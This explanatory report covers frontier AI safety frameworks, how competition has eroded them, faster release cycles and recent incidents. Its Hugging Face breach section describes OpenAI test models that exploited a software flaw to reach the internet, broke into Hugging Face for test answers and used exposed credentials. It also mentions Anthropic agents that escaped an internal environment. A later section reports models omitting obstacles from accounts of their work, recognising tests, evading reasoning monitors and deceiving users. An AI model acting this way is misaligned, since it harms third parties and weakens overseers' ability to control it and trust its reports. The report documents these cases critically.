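Twenty companies eventually signed, but eight of them still had no published framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

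A dozen companies now publish a framework, but the stronger contents have not spread among rivals, even though any company could have copied them from a public document. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

Even a precise framework does little good if nobody checks that the company follows it. In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* named only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as having committed to outside reviews. Government pressure may change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

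### Faster releases and shorter tests

The pace of releases is a rough measure of competitive speed.

| Developer | Earlier interval | Later interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new generation | GPT-4 to GPT-5: 29 months | GPT-5 to GPT-6: 15 months at most |
| OpenAI, first update | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo: 8 months | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3: 8 months | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6: 10 weeks |
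| Google | Gemini 1 to Gemini 2: 12 months | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3: 11 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic sped up much more than Google did between full generations. The comparison is loose, because companies choose their own version numbers and a small update needs less testing than a new generation. But when rivals release more often, a developer that delays falls further behind. A two-month delay is a quarter of a cycle if a rival improves its model every eight months, and most of a cycle if the rival does so every ten weeks.

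Testing time is harder to track because developers rarely publish it. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some staff and outside testers were getting only days to test the company's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 that spring.

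OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it thoroughly tested models that might pose catastrophic risks. Automation can save time without making a test worse, but it helps less with unfamiliar problems, as the GPT-4o update showed.

In 2025, several safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 about six weeks after release.

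In each case, the company had released the model on its own schedule and left the document for later. California's SB 53 has since barred large developers from publishing late, but they can still meet the deadline by testing less.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks to take account of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's.

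OpenAI reasons that a safeguard protects the public less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If another company's model already gives out instructions for a weapon, ChatGPT's refusal to do so prevents little harm. But a second unsafe model can still reach more people, and the clause lets the least careful developer influence the standards of the others.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The 2024 version had already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

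Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added regular risk reports, outside reviews of some of them, and a public list of safety goals. These give outsiders more to examine but don't oblige the company to stop anything.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened earlier commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute's grades hardly reflect this. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition, because the new policy is more detailed and detail raises the score. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established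 a lasting alternative.

These revisions are the most direct evidence for Hendrycks's 2023 claim, because the companies give competition as the reason. Anthropic's argument also has some merit. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, a team that is careful alone mostly just lets a less careful team win. A company that believes this has good reason to support a binding rule for everyone, and by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each would stop only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

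### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, with their usual refusals reduced to measure their full abilities. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that the platform Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

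Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it, and disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the source on July 21, the week after that disclosure, and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was the kind of loss of control that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, although far short of a catastrophe.

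OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face was already containing the attack. A smaller company might not have caught it so quickly. OpenAI's review then found a few cases of its models using exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on other services.

The company changed its practices, citing the breach. It imposed strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" until the flaws were fixed, shut down the prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior. Developers rarely admit that a safety measure slows their work, so this admission is somewhat significant, even though the controls were a response to open security holes and may have been temporary.

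There is no similar sign that OpenAI delayed a product. It had released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and the actions it announced did not include withdrawing the model. Keeping it available is defensible because the public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI also stressed that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. By mid-November it had released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

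Anthropic's agents had also escaped from an internal environment and hacked other companies, so rivals could not treat the breach as one company's mistake. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack and that members of Congress demanded urgent action. The EU's questions and California's lawsuit followed in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues write that by December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which is close to the aviation-style rules Hendrycks wanted.

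### What recent tests show about behavior

Report cards mostly grade what companies do, while the system cards that developers publish with new models contain some evidence of how the models behave. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1 percent of the model's responses in conversations typical of real ChatGPT use involved deception, down from 4.8 percent for o3. The improvement had no obvious legal cause, but a commercial motive is easy to see, since a customer who catches a model lying about its work has less reason to trust it.

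The results for GPT-6.2 were more mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

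That kind of omission makes the work harder to audit, because a user who doesn't know about the missing file can't judge the result. Market pressure may also be slow to correct it, since the customer sees a finished task and has no reason to complain. OpenAI found that added instructions substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, but like Replit's separate databases, this fix applies to only one product.

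GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when someone was testing it, according to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the release. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic had already reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit.

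A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's engines did. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training can favor whatever behavior scores well. The fall in improper actions may still be real, but the same test score is now weaker evidence of good behavior than it was in 2023.

Tests by outsiders have a different weakness, because they usually compare companies at only one point in time. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker launched in December that found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. If the tracker repeats the same tests for several years, it could provide the trend data that is missing now.

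### When companies held back

Some developers have given up speed or capability for safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, then released it about three weeks later. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the delay made sense even for a company in a hurry. The model was also a side product, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after releasing it.

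In 2026, Anthropic withheld something more valuable, its model Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The company gave access to selected organizations and waited until June to release Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic sacrificed sales, but not all of them, since the selected organizations included large customers. The publicity also advertised its technical lead.

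The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, describe a similar step with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first offered only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities. These are the clearest cases since 2023 of outside pressure changing when a frontier model reached the public. The pressure came from security officials worried about hacking. Customers, plaintiffs and AI-specific laws in Europe and US states had not had a comparable effect.

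Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the last one.

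The choice suits an open-weight model, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can teach the model what it never learned. It did not visibly hurt Moonshot in the market, although Hendrycks expected a developer that removes a risky trait to lose ground to one that keeps it. In early December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on a widely used index of capability. However, few paying customers needed the trait that Moonshot removed.

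### Resignations and proposed limits

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

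David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its restrictions after the Hugging Face breach are evidence that it slows research when necessary, but its release schedule offers little evidence that it does the same for products.

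Robinson's departure is significant because he knew how OpenAI prepared the documents that outside graders rely on, although people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. The complaint was not new. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 as co-leader of its team for controlling future AI, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many of them do, the companies will lose some of the people who argue internally for delay.

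On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word pieces in a sample, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability is one in two. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models below a certain value unless the developer had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

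Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more of this training.

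The proposal addresses the reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for weakening their own promises, since an agreed limit would also apply to rivals. But developers would have little reason to trust a measure that a rival can satisfy while its models become more dangerous. As of early December, no developer had agreed to a limit.
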